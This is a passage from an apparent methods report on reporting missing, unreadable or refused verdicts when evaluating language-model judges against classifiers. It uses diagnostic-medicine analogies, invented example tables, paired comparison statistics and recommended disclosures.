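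Neither figure describes what would happen in the clinic, where a patient with an inconclusive scan would need a further examination, just like a patient with a positive one. Shinkins and colleagues therefore count inconclusive scans as positive, which lowers the share of positive results that were really cancer from 99% to 58%. Likewise, if the shop plans to block every reply that gets no verdict, its estimate for the whole system should count a missing verdict as "violation".

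Most of this also applies to language models, including the six-cell table, the list of causes, and the worst and best cases. Unlike a hospital testing patients, an evaluator can change a prompt and repeat the whole test in an afternoon. This makes failures easier to fix, but it also makes it easier to run a test several times and publish the best result.

Medicine's experience also suggests that a checklist is not enough. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews of how well researchers followed the original 2003 STARD and found that only 400 of 1,156 studies (35%) properly reported their inconclusive and missing results. *STARD 2015* did not solve the problem. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* checked 114 studies that one radiology journal published in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% explained how they handled unclear results, and fewer than 20% included the table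 of results against the true condition.

When a paper doesn't make clear how it counted unreadable results, readers can sometimes work out the rule if it reports enough numbers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* reports heart scans of 285 blood vessels, 78 of them unreadable. Accuracy was 87% without the unreadable vessels and 66% with them. Scoring all 78 as wrong would have given about 63%, so the researchers must have used another rule. Including the unreadable vessels also lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%, while the share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%. These figures fit only if the researchers counted all 78 vessels as diseased, which was right for about eight of them. Readers would not need this calculation if the paper had stated the rule.

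### Decisions before the test

An evaluator who chooses the counting rule after seeing the results can choose the one that favours a preferred model. The shop should therefore write down its main counting rule before the run, along with the classifier's threshold, the parser, the retry policy and the comparison that will decide which model it buys. It can use a small pilot on separate messages to find a token cap that lets each model finish.

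Li and colleagues set the thresholds and rules for some of their main analyses before seeing the test data. They labelled their other analyses exploratory, so readers can tell which results were planned.

Plans can still fail during a run. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the software did not repeat a request when GPT-4.1 returned an unreadable verdict. But several days later the researchers reran 14 Claude prompts that had returned unreadable verdicts, and the software for Gemini repeated failed items whenever it restarted. The judges therefore had different numbers of chances to return a readable verdict. The paper reports these exceptions, so readers can take them into account.

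Before calculating any scores, the shop should check the totals for each label, which is how Aamir and Bin Adil found their parser error. If the shop then changes the parser, it should run the new version on every model's saved replies and publish both sets of scores. Correcting it only for the model that seems to be failing would give that model an advantage.

### Counts by class and by cause

Suppose the shop tests a purpose-built classifier and a chat model on the same 1,000 replies. These invented figures show the results:

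| Model | True class | Verdict: violation | Verdict: no violation | No usable verdict | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 200 violations | 164 | 36 | 0 | 100% |
| Classifier | 800 clean replies | 56 | 744 | 0 | 100% |
| Chat model | 200 violations | 148 | 16 | 36 | 82.0% |
| Chat model | 800 clean replies | 32 | 744 | 24 | 97.0% |

Every accuracy figure in the rest of the report can be calculated from this table. The classifier got 908 of the 1,000 replies right, or 90.8%. The chat model got 892 right, which is 94.9% of the 940 replies it gave a verdict on and 89.2% of all 1,000. If all 60 missing verdicts had been right, it would have scored 95.2%.

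The split by class also shows which measures the missing verdicts distort. Ma and colleagues point out that if results are missing at random within each class, sensitivity and specificity stay accurate, but precision, the share of positive results that are correct, does not. Here, 148 of the chat model's 180 "violation" verdicts were right, a precision of 82.2%. But far more verdicts were missing for violations than for clean replies, so violations are underrepresented among the model's answers. If the verdicts were missing at random within each class, precision on the full set would have been 84.5%.

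The shop also needs to know why the 60 verdicts are missing. These causes are invented too:

| Cause | Violations | Clean replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token cap reached | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Finished, but no readable label | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Refusal | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Provider's content filter | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Connection failed after retries | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 |

Two-thirds of the missing violations came from the token cap, so the shop should try a larger cap before it rejects the chat model. A better parser could recover at most 15 verdicts, and only four of those are for violations.

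Bellibatlu and colleagues set a good example by recording refusals separately from malformed replies. Their software saves the text of malformed replies without guessing the nearest label. They warn that software which recognises only one model family's form of refusal would report a refusal rate of zero for all other families. They also ask each question in two wordings and report how often a model refuses both and how often it refuses only one. A model that refuses only one wording may answer if the evaluator rephrases the question.

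When a test has several stages, the report should count failures at each stage separately. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma and colleagues started with 57,120 planning tasks, but the models under test produced usable plans for only 53,608 (93.8%). The judges then gave no verdict in about 3.3% of their calls. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, a given judge would return a verdict for about 91% of the original tasks. Reporting only the judges' 3.3% would leave out the larger loss, which occurred at the planning stage.

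If one reply can contain several verdicts, the total should also count verdicts rather than replies. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov and colleagues sometimes ask for five verdicts in one reply and count each separately, so a reply with four readable verdicts contributes four valid verdicts out of five. If they counted replies, they would have to call that reply entirely valid or entirely invalid.

### Comparing models on the same items

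Two models are easier to compare when they are tested on the same items, because the items that both get right, or both get wrong, don't favour either model. McNemar's test uses only the items where one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models were equally accurate, these items should split about evenly between them.

In Shin's study, only the auditor was right about manifestation for 39 replies, and only the judge was right for 170. A split that uneven would almost never happen by chance. The judge's accuracy was higher by (170 − 39) / 720, or 18.2 percentage points. As Cohen and colleagues note, a significance test does not give the size of a difference, so a report should include the difference and its confidence interval.

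Let b be the number of items that only the first model gets right, c the number that only the second gets right, and n the number of items compared. Then:

difference = (c − b) / n

95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n

This formula works well when b and c are not too small. A missing verdict fits into it easily, because the shop can mark it as wrong and keep the item. In the invented test, suppose the classifier was right about 42 of the 60 replies that the chat model failed to answer. The shop can then compare the two models in three ways:

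| Comparison | Items | Only classifier right | Only chat model right | Chat model's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items, missing verdicts wrong | 1,000 | 66 | 50 | −1.6 (−3.7 to 0.5) |
| Items that both answered | 940 | 24 | 50 | 2.8 (1.0 to 4.6) |
| All items, missing verdicts right | 1,000 | 24 | 68 | 4.4 (2.5 to 6.3) |

If missing verdicts count as wrong, the classifier is slightly more accurate, but the interval for the difference includes zero and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.16. A gap this large would be fairly common between two equally accurate models. On the replies for which both gave a verdict, the chat model is more accurate, by a margin that chance would not easily explain.

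Both results can hold because the chat model is more accurate when it answers but loses enough verdicts to cancel that advantage. The 60 cases with missing replies do seem harder, since the classifier got 70% of them right and 92% of the rest, but the chat model would need to get only 16 of them right to match the classifier. If the shop can fix the token cap, the chat model is probably the better choice. If it has to use the model as tested, and a missing verdict is as bad as a wrong one, the test doesn't show which model is better.

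On tasks where any judge refused, Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly compare the judges twice, first on the items that all of them answered and then with every refusal counted as a failure. Comparing two models at a time keeps more items than requiring an answer from every model, but each pair is then compared on its own set of items.

The formula assumes that items are independent, which fails if several replies come from the same conversation. A bootstrap can allow for this. The evaluator draws whole conversations at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample has as many as the original test, then calculates the difference between the models. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies. Li and colleagues used 2,000 such samples and kept together all items that shared a source question. Each sample must include the same items for both models, as in the paired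 comparisons by Igoe and colleagues, and must keep items with missing verdicts.

### What a perfect record proves

A model that never failed in a test can still fail later. If its true failure rate is p and each call is independent, the chance of no failures in n calls is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

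p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

With its larger token cap, GPT-6 Astra returned a valid verdict for all 495 claims in the test by do Rosario and Atef. The 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of missing verdicts is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/495), or about 0.6%. At that rate, a shop that checked 100,000 messages a month would be missing about 600 verdicts a month.

| Calls without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (one-sided 95%) |
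|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 495 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 5,172 | 0.06% |

The last row applies to JEV and the five language models that never failed in the fifteen-judge comparison. To show with the same confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 calls in a row without a failure.

The limit applies only to items similar to those tested, run with the same settings. A test of 500 short messages, for example, gives almost no information about failures on long ones. The limit is also too optimistic if failures cluster.

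The chat model's range of 89.2% to 95.2% accounts only for the missing verdicts, but another 1,000 replies would also give somewhat different results. A range of 87.1% to 96.4% accounts for both. It runs from the lower end of the confidence interval around 89.2% to the upper end of the confidence interval around 95.2%.

### Settings to disclose

The validity rate depends on the model, the prompt and the parser, so readers need to know all three to interpret it. Villuri and colleagues recommend that reports on a judge state how often its responses begin with a label, how the software reads the verdict, and which labels the prompt uses. They found that published evaluations omit these details and that most papers do not name their labels. In their own tests, how often a judge began with a label varied so widely that one paper cannot use another's rate in place of its own measurement.

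Papers should describe the parser exactly enough for someone else to reimplement it. For example, Mikhailov and colleagues list what their parser accepts, such as "Response A" or a verdict followed by an explanation, and what it rejects, including conflicting decisions, a copied template such as "A/B/Tie" with nothing chosen, and any output longer than 10,000 characters. The parser never infers a verdict from free text.

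Reasoning effort and the token cap matter for the same reason. Igoe and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol identical prompts, high reasoning effort and a cap of 24,000 tokens. Li and colleagues used different effort levels for different models and state that their settings imply different amounts of computation. Both approaches are acceptable, but a reader who did not know the settings might mistake a difference in effort for a difference between the models.

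*Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends that every benchmark for judges use software that enforces the answer format. After the researchers switched to such software, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge on every benchmark. This is good advice for studies of how judges decide, because missing verdicts interfere with the analysis. But a team that cannot enforce a format in its own system needs the validity rate without enforcement, so researchers should state which rate they report.

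The most useful thing a paper can disclose is its data. Igoe and colleagues released every model's prediction for every item. With item-level results, a reader can apply another counting rule or compare any two models on the items both answered, which summary tables rarely allow. Raw replies are even more useful because a reader can also test another parser. Using a different parser changed several models' scores in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*.

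### A sample report

This is how the shop might summarise its invented test. The counts, causes and paired comparisons above would go with it.

| | Classifier | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| **Results** | | |
| Usable verdicts | 1,000 of 1,000 | 940 of 1,000 |
| Validity rate (95% limits) | 100% (at least 99.7%) | 94.0% (92.4% to 95.3%) |
| Valid-only accuracy | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Attempted-item accuracy (95% interval) | 90.8% (88.8% to 92.4%) | 89.2% (87.1% to 91.0%) |
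| Possible accuracy with no verdicts missing | 90.8% | 89.2% to 95.2% |
| Recall, answered violations only | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| Recall, all violations | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| **Settings** | | |
| Version and test dates | Version 3, 1 to 2 December | Version 5.1, 1 to 2 December |
| Prompt | Rule and reply | Rule, reply and the two labels (full text attached) |
| Output | Score; 0.5 or more means "violation" | Free text ending in a label |
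| Token cap | None | 2,000, including reasoning |
| Reasoning effort | None | Low |
| Parser | None | Last line must match a label exactly |
| Retries | Two, for connection errors only | Two, for connection errors only |
| Main counting rule, set in advance | Missing is wrong | Missing is wrong |

The two recall rows show the effect of this choice most clearly. The chat model catches 90.2% of the violations for which it gives a valid verdict, but only 74.0% of all violations. The classifier's recall is 82.0%, between the two. A table with just the valid-only figures would make the chat model look better on every metric.

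### When a sentence is enough

Most tests of strong current models will not need all of this. If almost every item gets a usable verdict, one sentence can replace the table: "The model returned a usable verdict for 4,998 of 5,000 items, and we scored the other two as wrong."

To check whether missing verdicts could change a ranking, the shop can score them as wrong for both models and compare the accuracy gap with the share of verdicts that the lower-scoring model is missing. If the gap is larger, that model would stay behind even if all its missing verdicts had been right. In the invented test, the chat model trails by 1.6 points and is missing 6% of its verdicts, so the missing verdicts could reverse the ranking, and a sentence reporting them would not be enough.

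Even a short report needs to give the validity rate for each class if one class is rare. Suppose only 20 of 5,000 messages are violations and the auditor gives no verdict on 10 messages. Its validity rate is 99.8%, but if all 10 are violations, it has failed to judge half of the messages the shop most wants to find.
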